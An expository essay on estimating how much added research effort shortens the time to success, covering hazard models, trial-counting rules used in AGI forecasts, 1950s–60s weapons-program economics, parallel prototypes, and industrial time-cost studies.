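# Estimating the elasticity of time-to-success with respect to research effort

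## What the elasticity measures and why it decides how trials are counted

The time elasticity of research effort is the percentage by which the time to success falls when the rate of effort, in people or money, rises by 1%. Military planners wanted this number in the 1950s to judge crash weapons programs, and managers of factories and software projects wanted it for their schedules. Economists estimate closely related quantities for whole fields of research. The elasticity also matters to people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Many of them implicitly assume a value for it when they choose what to count as a trial.

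If a goal would take 20 years at the present level of effort and a sponsor multiplies that effort by ten, the wait becomes 20 × 10^(−ε) years, where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0, the goal still takes 20 years. The wait falls to 12.6 years at 0.2, 6.3 years at 0.5, and 2 years at 1. The difference between elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 is therefore more than six years.

### Staff and budget

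The effort rate, R, is the number of people, or the amount of inflation-adjusted money, that a project applies to its goal each year. Total effort, C, is what the project has used by the end. If the rate holds steady for T years, C = R × T. For example, a hundred people working for ten years is an effort rate of 100 and a total effort of 1,000 person-years. The time elasticity, ε, describes how T changes with R. If ε is the same at every scale, T is proportional to R^(−ε).

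Cost analysts usually put the question the other way round and ask what it costs to finish early. Their number is the time-cost elasticity, η, the percentage by which total cost rises when a manager cuts the completion time by 1%. The two convert easily. Cost is rate multiplied by time, so for small changes the percentages add: the change in cost equals the change in rate plus the change in time. Cut the time by 1% and let the cost rise by η percent. The effort rate must then have risen by 1 + η percent. That increase bought a 1% saving in time, which gives

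ε = 1/(1 + η).

If hurrying costs nothing extra, η is 0 and ε is 1. An η of 1 corresponds to an ε of 0.5, and an η of 4 to an ε of 0.2.

"Twice the resources" can mean twice the staff or twice the total person-years, and people easily confuse the two. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a project needs 100 people for ten years. Doubling the staff to 200 shortens the project to 7.1 years and raises the total to about 1,414 person-years, an increase of 41%. Doubling the total to 2,000 person-years allows a staff of 400, who finish in five years. The elasticity of time with respect to total person-years is 1/η, or ε/(1 − ε), which is larger than ε for any ε between 0 and 1. In this example it equals 1, so anyone who mistook it for the staff elasticity would wrongly conclude that the work divides perfectly among any number of people. When ε is 1, the project takes 1,000 person-years at any staffing level, so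 the effect of doubling the total is undefined.

Values above 1 are mathematically possible. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, modelled a firm that must cover a known distance to reach a prize. Spending below some minimum produces no progress, and above the minimum each extra dollar a year adds less speed than the one before. Just above the minimum, doubling spending more than doubles the pace, so hurrying saves money, η is negative and ε is greater than 1. At the spending rate that gives the most progress per dollar, ε is exactly 1. Grossman and Shapiro found that a firm with no preference for early results would hold its spending at that rate throughout. A firm that discounts the future always spends faster. If real sponsors behave at all like that firm, the projects available for study are already running where ε is below 1. This is a theoretical reason to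 expect estimates below 1, though it doesn't show how far below.

### From effort to hazard

A known distance is an odd way to describe research, because its difficulty is usually unknown. Economists who study research races mostly use a hazard instead, which is the chance per unit of time that success comes, given that it has not come yet. If the hazard stays constant at 5% a year, the expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which each of n firms spends x and has a constant hazard h(x), so the first success arrives after an expected 1/(n × h(x)) years.

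Suppose the hazard equals a × R^λ, where R is the effort rate and a is a constant. The power λ is called the parallel exponent. It is below 1 when people working at the same time waste some of their effort, for instance by duplicating one another's work. The expected time to success is 1/(a × R^λ), so 1% more effort shortens it by λ percent, and ε equals λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort raises a hazard of 5% a year to 15.8% and cuts the expected wait from 20 years to 6.3. The chance of success within five years rises from 22% to 55%.

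Loury's formula also shows that λ depends on how a sponsor adds the effort. Doubling the number of firms, with each spending as before, doubles the combined hazard because the formula treats their chances as independent. If each firm doubles its spending instead, the change in the hazard depends on h(x), and the increase may be much smaller. A planner who funds separate teams is relying on the independence Loury assumed, which the teams will not have if they all chase the same idea.

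ε can equal λ even if the hazard is not constant. In a second version of their model, Grossman and Shapiro made the distance to the prize unknown and defined the hazard per unit of progress, with spending setting the speed of progress. The hazard per year is the hazard per unit of progress multiplied by the speed. If speed is proportional to R^λ, a team with ten times the effort makes the same progress in 1/10^λ of the time, and its hazard per unit of progress is the same at every point. So ε still equals λ, whether success becomes more or less likely as the work advances.

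The equality fails when past work continues to raise the chance of success. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected to "memoryless" models, in which the hazard depends only on current effort and past learning has no effect. His hazard has one part proportional to current effort and another that depends on the firm's accumulated stock of knowledge, raised to a power ψ. He did not calculate a time elasticity, but one follows from his equation if the hazard has only the knowledge part, the firm forgets nothing, and effort is constant at R. After t years the stock is R × t, the hazard is proportional to (R × t)^ψ, and the expected time to success is proportional to R^(−ψ/(1 + ψ)). If ψ is 1, doubling effort doubles the hazard on any given date, but ε is only 0.5 because success tends to come sooner, which leaves the stock less time to build up.

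Doraszelski gives the example of research on bacterial cultures, where an experiment begun today gives results only after the culture has grown. Knowing how strongly the hazard on a given date responds to effort is therefore not always enough to determine ε. For the rest of this section, we assume that the hazard depends only on current effort, as most trial-counting forecasts implicitly require.

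### Counting failures

Forecasters rarely know the hazard. They know only that people have tried for some time and failed. The oldest way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It divides the record into trials, each a unit of time or effort treated as one chance of reaching the goal. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown probability of success, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any evidence. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 2). Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, started his forecast of AGI from this rule. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI began, he had 64 failed years by 2020, which gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance within the next 16 years. He rejected this result, chiefly because the rule gives the first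 year of trying a 50% chance of success.

The rule has another defect, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, demonstrated with earthquakes. Suppose a region has had a decade without one. A seismologist who treats the decade as a single trial gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. A colleague who treats it as ten trials of a year each gets 11/21, or 52%. The ground is the same for both of them. Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to drop separate trials and assume a constant but unknown rate in continuous time. After T years without success, the chance of no success in the next t years is

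T/(T + t).

Measuring time in months or years now gives the same answer, because only the ratio of future to past exposure matters. For Davidson's 64 years and 16 years, the formula gives a 64/80 chance of failure, so the chance of success is again 20%.

Whether exposure should mean years or researcher-years depends on λ. If the hazard is a × R^λ and a is unknown, a year with R researchers contributes R^λ units of exposure. Exposure is therefore the number of calendar years when λ is 0 and the number of researcher-years when λ is 1. For values in between, a year with more researchers counts for more, but less than proportionally. At 0.5, a year with a hundred times the staff counts as ten ordinary years.

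The choice can outweigh everything else in the forecast. For example, a field might have had 100 researchers working for 30 years without success, and will have 1,000 working for the next ten. One unit of exposure here is a year's work by the original 100.

| λ | Past exposure | Exposure in the next ten years | Chance of success in those ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calendar years) | 30 | 10 | 25% |
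| 0.2 | 30 | 15.8 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 31.6 | 51% |
| 1 (researcher-years) | 30 | 100 | 77% |

Every row uses the same history and rule. After 30 units of failure, the formula gives even odds of success within another 30 units. The enlarged field completes those units in 30, 18.9, 9.5 or 3 years as λ goes from 0 to 1, calculated as 30 × 10^(−λ), as for the 20-year goal. The unit a forecaster chooses for counting failures therefore implies an elasticity.

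If effort never changes, λ doesn't affect the result, because past and future years carry equal weight. If effort shrinks, counting researcher-years gives the lower probability of success instead of the higher one. With 1,000 researchers for 30 years without success and then 100 for ten, counting calendar years still gives a 25% chance of success in those ten years, while counting researcher-years gives about 3%. Counting researcher-years is therefore not inherently optimistic. It treats past failure as stronger evidence against future success when the past field was larger relative to the future one.

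Davidson's report contains a plain case of such weighting. Some might say that people have been trying to automate their work since antiquity, so that the count should begin in 5000 BC. That would add nearly 7,000 failed years. Davidson thought it absurd to give an ancient year the same weight as a modern one, and in one version he weighted each year by world population, on the reasoning that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress. The 7,000 years shrank to 168 trials. That reasoning amounts to λ = 1, with the whole population standing in for researchers. (His main alternatives to calendar years count percentage increases in total researcher-years or in computing power, which brings in a further assumption about how difficulty grows.)

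Such a count also leaves out everything except the final failure or success. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled firms that do not know their true hazard and learn about it during the race. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm is more likely to lose, but it also has reason to think the project is easier than it had feared. Forecasters can learn from partial successes in a similar way, but a tally of failures omits them whatever the value of λ.

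### Why one elasticity may not fit every scale

ε may differ between a 1% increase in effort and a tenfold one, although the discussion so far has treated it as a single number. The simplest reason is that some steps have to wait for others. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when AGI has come within reach of a project like the wartime atomic bomb program, links funding's effect on the speed of research to the structure of the problem. A sponsor can set up research units to pursue several candidate approaches in parallel, but investment generally does less to speed up work on known sub-problems that must be solved in sequence. A step that is slow by nature, such as lengthy real-time training in the physical world, limits how fast the whole project can go.

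The smallest model with this feature is

T = S + P/m.

Here S is the number of years that no amount of effort can shorten, P is the number of years the divisible work would take at present effort, and m is the multiple of present effort. S is the serial floor, the minimum time left when unlimited effort is available. An extra 1% of effort takes 1% off the divisible part and nothing off the rest. The elasticity is therefore the divisible part's share of the total time, (P/m)/(S + P/m). With S at 3 years and P at 7:

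| Effort multiple (m) | Time to success, years | Total effort, in years of present staffing | ε at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 37 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 307 | 0.02 |

An estimate of ε is of little use without the range of effort over which it was measured. The same project looks highly responsive to effort at its present size and almost unresponsive at a hundred times that size. An analyst who measured 0.70 from a small change in staffing and applied it to a tenfold increase would predict success in 2.0 years, a year below the floor. The correct figure is 3.7 years. The single elasticity that gives the right answer is 0.43 for a tenfold increase and 0.62 for a doubling.

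The column for total effort assumes that everyone stays on the payroll during the serial steps. Suppose instead that the sponsor kept only the original staff for those three years and added people only for the divisible work. Total effort would then equal ten years of present staffing, however many people were added. A cost study would find η equal to 0, and the conversion formula would give an ε of 1, even though the serial steps would still take three years. The formula holds only when the effort rate is constant throughout the project, which is worth checking before converting any cost figure.

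A delay can lower the elasticity without setting a minimum time to success. In Doraszelski's bacterial example, some cultures give results early and others late. With few experiments and a long expected wait, the time the cultures take to grow hardly matters, and ε is close to 1. With very many experiments, success tends to come from the few early results, and ε falls toward 0.5 but no lower, however much effort rises.

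How much this matters in practice depends on how far effort will exceed the observed range. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that λ is fixed in the standard growth models used to study automated research, so each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. He thinks this is implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. What creates such limits, and whether better tools would lift them, is disputed.

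If the elasticity falls as a field grows, no single λ can correctly weight both the years with few researchers and the years with many. A λ fitted to the field's early growth will overcount trials in its later years.

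## Weapons programs and parallel prototypes, 1958 to 1967

In the 1950s the American armed services often wanted weapons sooner than developers could deliver them. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) put the usual time from the start of development to operational use at five to ten years. Two groups of economists tried to work out what faster development would cost. One, which included Klein, was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. The other was the Weapons Acquisition Research Project at Harvard, where Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer wrote *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962).

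### The cost-time curve

Peck and Scherer drew a curve of a project's total cost against its expected completion time. According to Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, they built on a suggestion they had heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Over its main range, the curve slopes down because a project with more time costs less. It is steeper at shorter completion times, so each additional month saved costs more than the one before.

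A manager can shorten a project in three ways, each of which involves some waste. The manager can add staff, but each extra engineer saves less time than the one before. The manager can also overlap steps, such as by starting a second round of tests before all the results of the first are in, and may then have to redo some of the work. Or the manager can fund parallel approaches to the same problem and discard all but one. The curve steepens because a sensible manager uses the least expensive time savings first.

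At the slow end the curve turns up again. A project pays for its managers and buildings every month, however little gets done, so past some point further delay adds more in overheads than it saves. *Cost, Schedule, and Performance Tradeoffs in the Acquisition of Major Weapon Systems* (Voltz, 1992), a later review of cost models, gives a similar account of both ends. ε is below 1 where the curve slopes down and above 1 where overheads make it rise.

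Scheduling engineers derived a similar curve from a list of tasks. Between about 1957 and 1961 they developed the critical-path method, which arranges a project's tasks in a network and finds the longest chain, which sets the completion date. Each task has a normal duration and a shorter, more expensive "crash" duration. To finish a week sooner, the planner shortens the cheapest task on the longest chain. Soon a second chain is equally long, and the planner must pay to shorten both.

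For example, two tasks might start together, one lasting ten weeks and the other eight, and a third task lasting six weeks might start when both are done. The planner can shorten the first task to as little as six weeks at a cost of $3,000 for each week saved, the second to six weeks at $4,000 a week, and the third to four weeks at $5,000 a week. The three tasks cost $100,000 at their normal durations, and overheads add $4,000 a week.

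| Completion, weeks | Cost of the tasks | Cost with overheads |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $100,000 | $164,000 |
| 14 | $106,000 | $162,000 |
| 12 | $116,000 | $164,000 |
| 10 | $130,000 | $170,000 |

Shortening the project by the first two weeks saves more money than it costs. Cutting the last two weeks costs a net $6,000, and no amount of spending brings completion below ten weeks. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, pointed out that most studies of this kind assume from the start that extra manpower on a task brings diminishing returns. They also assume that every task on the list will succeed, which is often uncertain in research.

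### What the program records could show

Peck and Scherer had records of weapons programs, but they could not estimate the slope of the curve from them. That would require running the same project at different speeds, and Scherer noted that researchers can seldom repeat a development project under controlled conditions. Peck and Scherer could, however, compare plans with outcomes. Williamson, in a later study of weapons programs, cites their correlation of 0.57 between schedule slippage and cost overruns.

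Unexpected trouble makes a program both slower and more expensive, so delay and cost would be correlated even if speeding up a program always raised its cost. The correlation therefore doesn't show that speed saves money. An analyst who compared easy programs with hard ones could find that the slowest received the most money and wrongly conclude that effort delays success. Peck and Scherer's curve instead describes one project of a given difficulty, run at different speeds.

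In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962), Marshall and Meckling at RAND compared early predictions of the first operational date with the actual date for ten weapon systems. On average, the systems arrived two years late and took 1.5 times as long as predicted, with ratios ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. None of the ten had received less development money than planned, so budget cuts do not explain the delays.

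Costs were even harder to predict. For 22 systems, the final production cost per unit averaged 2.4 or 3.2 times the earliest estimate, depending on which of two analysts adjusted for inflation and output. Performance fell short by much less. The services penalized contractors more heavily for missing a specification than for missing a deadline or a budget, so programs in trouble usually ran late or over budget.

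These errors are large compared with the effect of effort. Even after we correct the ten predictions for their average optimism, they are typically wrong by about a quarter. Doubling effort cuts the time by 13% if ε is 0.2, and by 29% if it is 0.5. Someone who compared five programs at normal effort with five at double effort would probably miss the 13% effect and might well miss the 29% effect, even if the programs were otherwise alike.

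### Nelson's fighter

RAND's answer to this uncertainty was to build competing prototypes. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, analyzed how many competing projects a sponsor should run in the early, cheaper stages of development. The case for running several was clearest when the sponsor sought a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. A 1961 paper by Nelson contains a numerical example, which Scherer sets out in full.

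The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several untried designs. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes one good design if it has any, and otherwise one poor one.

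With n prototypes, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6^n. The expected time in months is therefore

40 + 30 × 0.6^n,

and the expected cost in millions of dollars is

50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6^n.

| Prototypes | Chance that all are poor | Expected time, months | Expected cost, $ million | Cost if each month is worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58.0 | 90.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 50.8 | 88.0 | 138.8 |
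| 3 | 22% | 46.5 | 90.8 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 13% | 43.9 | 96.5 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 8% | 42.3 | 103.9 | 146.2 |

The second prototype costs $10 million and saves an expected $12 million in final development, so it makes the program both faster and cheaper. From the third onward, each additional prototype still saves time but raises the total cost. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

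Going from one prototype to two cuts the expected time by 12%, an elasticity of 0.19 with respect to the number of prototypes. From one to five, the elasticity is 0.20. It eventually falls because the example has two stages that must run in sequence and take at least 40 months in total, 20 for the prototype stage and 20 to complete even a good design. From one prototype to a hundred, the elasticity averages 0.08.

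The figure of 0.2 applies to the number of prototypes, which account for only a small part of the budget. Building five prototypes instead of one raises average monthly spending by just 58%, from $1.55 million to $2.45 million. Measured against average spending, ε over the same range is 0.69. This second figure requires caution because the effort rate is far from constant during the project. It is high because the extra money goes to early tests, where a small amount prevents a long delay. The same money would not shorten final development, whose length Nelson fixed.

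The elasticity also depends on how uncertain the designs are. If each design had a 90% chance of being good, doubling from one prototype to two would give an elasticity of 0.09 instead of 0.19. With Nelson's durations, the elasticity for that doubling is at most about 0.22, whatever the probability of a good design.

The RAND and Harvard economists disagreed about how uncertain weapons development was. In four of the six fighter programs Klein examined, the plane ended up with a different engine from the one planned. He also thought early tests were good value. A preliminary model of a jet engine, costing perhaps $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions of final performance than a design study did, while the full program could cost more than $150 million and still produce surprises.

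Scherer replied in a comment printed with Klein's paper. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical difficulties caused less than 30% of the time and cost errors in the programs the Harvard group had studied. He blamed much of the rest on estimates made to sell a program, changes of priority, shortages of money and slow decisions. One fighter, probably among Klein's six, had gone through four engines, but its planners had known from the start that it might use any of them. Klein wanted much more evidence, and objected that what looks obvious in retrospect doesn't show what people could have known when they made the decision.

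The disagreement matters for the elasticity because a second prototype saves little time if careful study of the drawings would reveal most of the problems. Scherer also named two drawbacks that Nelson's example omits. Parallel approaches spread the best engineers thinly, and they can generate options faster than managers can evaluate them. He had seen project management break down for this second reason. Nelson assumed that a fifth team would be as good as the first and that choosing among five designs would take no longer than choosing between two, so his 0.2 is probably too high for a project short of talent. William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom later studied actual projects in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) and showed that managers could feasibly collect the economic data needed to decide whether to pursue parallel approaches.

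### Searching among approaches that mostly fail

All of Nelson's designs eventually work. Scherer's 1966 paper dealt with searches in which most approaches fail, such as Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 filament materials for the electric lamp. In his basic model, every approach has the same cost, takes one period, and succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Only one approach needs to succeed, and the chance that at least one of N does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

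The sponsor decides how many approaches to run at once. With ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success, the overall chance is 89% on any schedule. Running them all together takes one period, and the sponsor pays for all ten. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success takes an average of 4.5 periods and 4.5 approaches. Increasing the rate of effort tenfold therefore shortens the project by a factor of 4.5, an ε of 0.65, and more than doubles its expected cost.

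Scherer proved that when a sponsor spreads a fixed number of approaches evenly over time, each further compression of the schedule costs more than the last. His proof derives Peck and Scherer's convex curve from uncertainty instead of from crowded workshops. His formula also implies that ε falls as the effort rate rises, because each approach takes a full period no matter how many others run in parallel. For 60 approaches with a 5% chance of success each, ε is 0.94 when the rate rises from one approach per period to five, and 0.36 when it rises from 20 to 60.

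For the same 60 approaches over six periods, with an overall success chance of 95%, Scherer found that the cheapest schedule for meeting a final deadline runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. The sponsor leaves most of the approaches until late, hoping that an early success will make them unnecessary. This saves only 3.3% of the expected cost of running ten in each period, and it lengthens the expected search from 2.4 periods to 2.9. The saving is unlikely to justify the delay for a sponsor who cares about the average wait. Scherer's numerical trials suggested that such a sponsor should start with slightly more approaches and taper off.

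He then allowed the approaches to have unequal chances of success. The trade-off remained, and the sponsor would try the most promising approaches first. Allowing for learning strengthened the case for working in series, because a sponsor who starts every approach at once cannot use the results of one to guide another.

Learning from failed attempts can lower the elasticity substantially. Suppose there is no limit on the number of attempts, and each path has an independent 5% chance of success each year. The first success takes 20 years on average with one path and 2.5 years with ten, so ε is 0.90. If every failed year on any path also adds five percentage points to the chance of every later attempt, the averages fall to 5.3 and 1.6 years, and ε drops to 0.52. Learning helps the single path more because ten paths make most of their attempts before there are any failures to learn from. The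 stock of knowledge in Doraszelski's model lowers the elasticity for a similar reason.

### Paths that fail together

The 2.5-year estimate depends on the ten paths having independent outcomes. The next table shows the effect of correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, all the paths share a single outcome in half of the years, chosen at random, and have independent outcomes in the other half.

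| Paths | Years if independent | Years at correlation 0.5 | Years at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

For a tenfold increase, ε is 0.90 in the first case, 0.65 in the second and 0.23 in the third. A permanent error that all the paths share does more damage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every path relies on the same false assumption and can never succeed, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance a year. A single path still has a 5% chance in its first year, as before. But ten such paths have only a 50% chance of success within ten years, compared with 99% for ten independent paths, and adding teams cannot raise the 50%.

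Scherer expected this problem inside any single organization, where parallel teams tend to follow the narrow line of thought that its professional leaders favor. His "glaring example" was the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, one method of protecting a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. A sponsor who wants independent paths may therefore have to fund rival organizations, or at least methods that rely on different physics.

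Scherer recounts that American authorities at first supported five approaches to producing fissionable material for the atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and continued four of them into production. The methods' ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the two favorites in December 1941, but the centrifuge proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

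A sponsor who had backed only the centrifuge would have had to start again. The routes were not pure substitutes, however, because gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. A second success was therefore useful, whereas in Scherer's basic model it is redundant. How much time the parallel routes saved is unknown, because nobody ran the project with only one.

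### Objections to the trade-off

General Bernard Schriever, who led the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between time and cost, and that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. If he was right, ε is at least 1.

Scherer replied that Schriever had in mind the overhead stretch of the curve, where delay raises cost. Nobody should stay on that stretch, and the firm in Grossman and Shapiro's model never does. This is a good answer if the sponsor can tell where the stretch ends and if real programs spend enough to get past it. Scherer's 1966 paper had listed several ways in which running more approaches at once could lower costs: teams might exchange ideas, share specialized equipment, or work harder because they have rivals. He doubted that these effects were generally strong enough to reverse the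 trade-off, but called this an empirical question with relatively little evidence. While Schriever was drawing on experience and Scherer on a model, measured values came later, from Edwin Mansfield's work on industrial projects, starting in 1971, and from regressions on weapon schedules, starting in 1978.

Thomas Marschak, an economist at RAND, raised a more technical objection in 1967, when he published a set of theorems about development under uncertainty. As Scherer describes them, the theorems suggested that parallel approaches could produce the convex cost-time curve, but that there could be important exceptions. Marschak had already worked with J. A. Yahav on *The Sequential Selection of Approaches to a Task* (1966), in which a developer pays a fixed cost to carry an approach from one decision point to the next and gets a new estimate of its value each time.

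The curve is not always convex. Suppose a missile needs two new components, and each has an even chance of taking one year or three. The missile has to wait for the slower one, so the expected time is 2.5 years. Paying for a back-up approach to one component, with the same odds, saves 0.25 years. A second back-up, for the other component, costs the same but saves 0.375 years, because the first back-up saves nothing if the other component takes three years. More effort still saves time, and later back-ups save less than the second. But such exceptions are another reason not to infer the effect of a large increase in effort from the effect of a small one.

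In Nelson's fighter example, two prototypes beat one on both time and cost, so it looks like an exception too. Scherer argued in 2011 that Nelson had left out an obvious alternative, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, tests it, and starts another design only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts in sequence, the expected cost is $80.4 million and the expected time is 65.7 months. Building two prototypes at once saves about 15 months compared with this plan but costs $7.6 million more, so there is again a trade-off between time and cost, with an ε of 0.74 measured against average spending.

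Scherer also calculated how a sponsor should schedule trials that each have a 1% chance of success, when success brings in 25 times the cost of a trial each year. If all the trials must happen in one year, the most profitable number is 108. If the sponsor can spread them over four years and stop at the first success, the most profitable number is 66 a year. Raising the annual number from 66 to 108 cuts the expected length of the search from 1.92 years to 1 year, which would imply an ε of about 1.3. But much of that apparent saving in time comes from giving up sooner, since the chance of ever succeeding is 66% under the one-year plan and 93% under the four-year plan.

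## Time-cost elasticities measured in industrial projects, from 1971

People who have run a development project may know roughly what a faster schedule would have cost, even though nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds. Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, used managers' estimates to quantify the curve that Peck and Scherer had drawn. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked how far a company could cut the time needed to bring a new product to market by spending more. They wrote that there was little or no information on this question except in a few areas, and they presented data on the curve's shape for 29 product innovations.

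### A curve for a single project

If a manager can price several schedules for one project, an economist can draw a curve through the answers and read η from its slope at the actual completion time. The curve should fall as the schedule lengthens, and it should rise without limit as the schedule approaches some minimum time. One formula with both features is

C = V × exp(φ/(t/α − 1)).

Here C is total cost and t is completion time. V is the cost that the project approaches when nobody is in a hurry, α is the minimum time, and φ sets how steeply cost climbs. There are three constants, so three priced schedules are enough to determine them. The elasticity is then

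η = φ × (t/α)/(t/α − 1)².

For example, a product might cost $10 million to develop in four years, with a minimum time of two years and φ equal to 0.5.

| Completion, years | Total cost, $ million | η | ε | Value of a year at which this schedule is best, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 16.5 |
| 2.5 | 44.8 | 10.0 | 0.09 | 179 |

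The last column comes from a simple rule for choosing a schedule. Finishing 1% sooner adds η percent to the cost and brings the benefits forward by 1% of the completion time. If each year saved is worth B, a firm that ignores interest on its costs should keep speeding up until

η × C = B × t.

A firm that gains $2.5 million from each year saved should take four years to develop this product, while one that gains $16.5 million should take three.

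In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield's group calculated how quickly firms should have carried out the projects to maximize expected profits, assuming the managers' estimates were right, and compared the results with the actual durations.

Under this rule, an elasticity measured at the actual schedule depends on how urgent the project is as well as on the technical problem. The two firms above face the same technical problem, but one would report an ε of 0.50 and the other 0.25, because the second is in more of a hurry. An estimate from an industry with little time pressure will therefore be too high for an urgent program, even if the work is otherwise similar.

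Mansfield and colleagues also studied how much firms overlapped the stages of a project, and how that overlap was related to the project's cost structure. A calculation shows why the two are connected. Suppose a project spends the same amount every month, and its managers start the second stage shortly before the first one ends but later have to redo a fraction q of that early work. Each month of overlap then saves 1 − q months and adds q months of spending, so η is q/(1 − q) and ε is 1 − q. If half of the early work is wasted, ε is 0.5.

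The result changes if the second stage is more expensive. Suppose it involves equipping a factory and costs twice as much per month as the project's average. Wasting half of the early work then gives an η of 2 and an ε of 0.33. Two projects with the same amount of rework can therefore have quite different elasticities if their spending is distributed differently across the stages.

### Plants abroad and oil facilities

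Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied how much it cost to set up manufacturing plants sooner, using 20 plants built abroad with American companies' technology. A company builds each plant only once, so the plant's time-cost curve has to rest on someone's judgment of what other schedules would have cost. The curves sloped downward, so η was positive and ε was below 1.

Teece found that η was higher for large projects, for projects run by larger firms, and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. He saw some similarity between these factors and those that determine the trade-off in technological innovation. With only 20 plants, it is hard to be sure which of the three mattered, since large firms presumably took on many of the large projects.

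The result for new technology matters most for research. A higher η means a lower ε, so extra money saved less time when people had less experience with the technology. Even the newest of these projects started from a technology that someone had already developed. If the pattern continues beyond them, ε should be even lower for a search for something that may not exist. This is a natural extrapolation, but it rests on a small sample.

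*The time-cost tradeoff in research and development* (Graves, 1989) reviewed the literature on the subject. Most of the theory assumed that shortening a project raises its cost, at least over the range where sensible firms operate.

A much larger study of investment projects found the reverse. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated time-cost elasticities for 459 oil and gas projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million by finishing a project a month sooner. Elasticities were negative for about 88% of the projects, and only 12% showed time compression diseconomies, the extra costs of doing something quickly.

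Converting a saving per month into an elasticity requires the project's size and length. If a facility costs $500 million and takes 40 months, one month is 2.5% of the time and $6.3 million is 1.26% of the cost, so η is about −0.5 and ε is about 2. An ε of 2 would mean that doubling the monthly spending finishes the facility in a quarter of the time, which is not credible. An elasticity above 1 can describe only the first part of a speed-up, while there is still idle time to remove.

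Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida thus agree with Teece that going faster costs more, but only for roughly one project in eight. For the rest, their result supports General Schriever's claim that the quickest way is also the cheapest. It also undermines the theoretical reason for expecting ε to be below 1, that a sensible sponsor always spends enough to get past the range where delay wastes money. If the estimates are right, most of these firms had not spent that much.

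Two explanations could reconcile the studies. First, they may have measured different things. A manager estimating the cost of a faster schedule for a plant probably assumes that everything else will go to plan, so the estimate describes the cost of hurrying a well-run project. Actual projects have late permits, idle crews and slow decisions, and removing those can save both time and money. Second, difficult projects are both late and expensive, so an estimate from actual projects that didn't fully adjust for difficulty would understate the cost of speed.

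The first explanation gives little reason for optimism about a large increase in research effort. A sponsor who multiplies the budget by ten soon runs out of idle time to remove, and must then pay for the kind of acceleration whose cost managers estimated for Teece.

### What a manager can judge

The great advantage of a manager's estimate is that it compares two schedules for one project, so the difficulty is the same in both.

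One objection is that people are poor at predicting how long research will take. Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, compared expected with actual durations in projects run by American defense contractors. A one-standard-deviation prediction error was a factor of about 1.6 in development and 1.8 in basic research. Both errors are larger than the effect of doubling the effort, which shortens a project by a factor of 1.4 when ε is 0.5.

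This objection is weaker than it looks, because general optimism cancels out of the elasticity. If a manager thinks every schedule would take half as long as it really would, the percentage difference between two schedules is still correct, and the same is true of cost.

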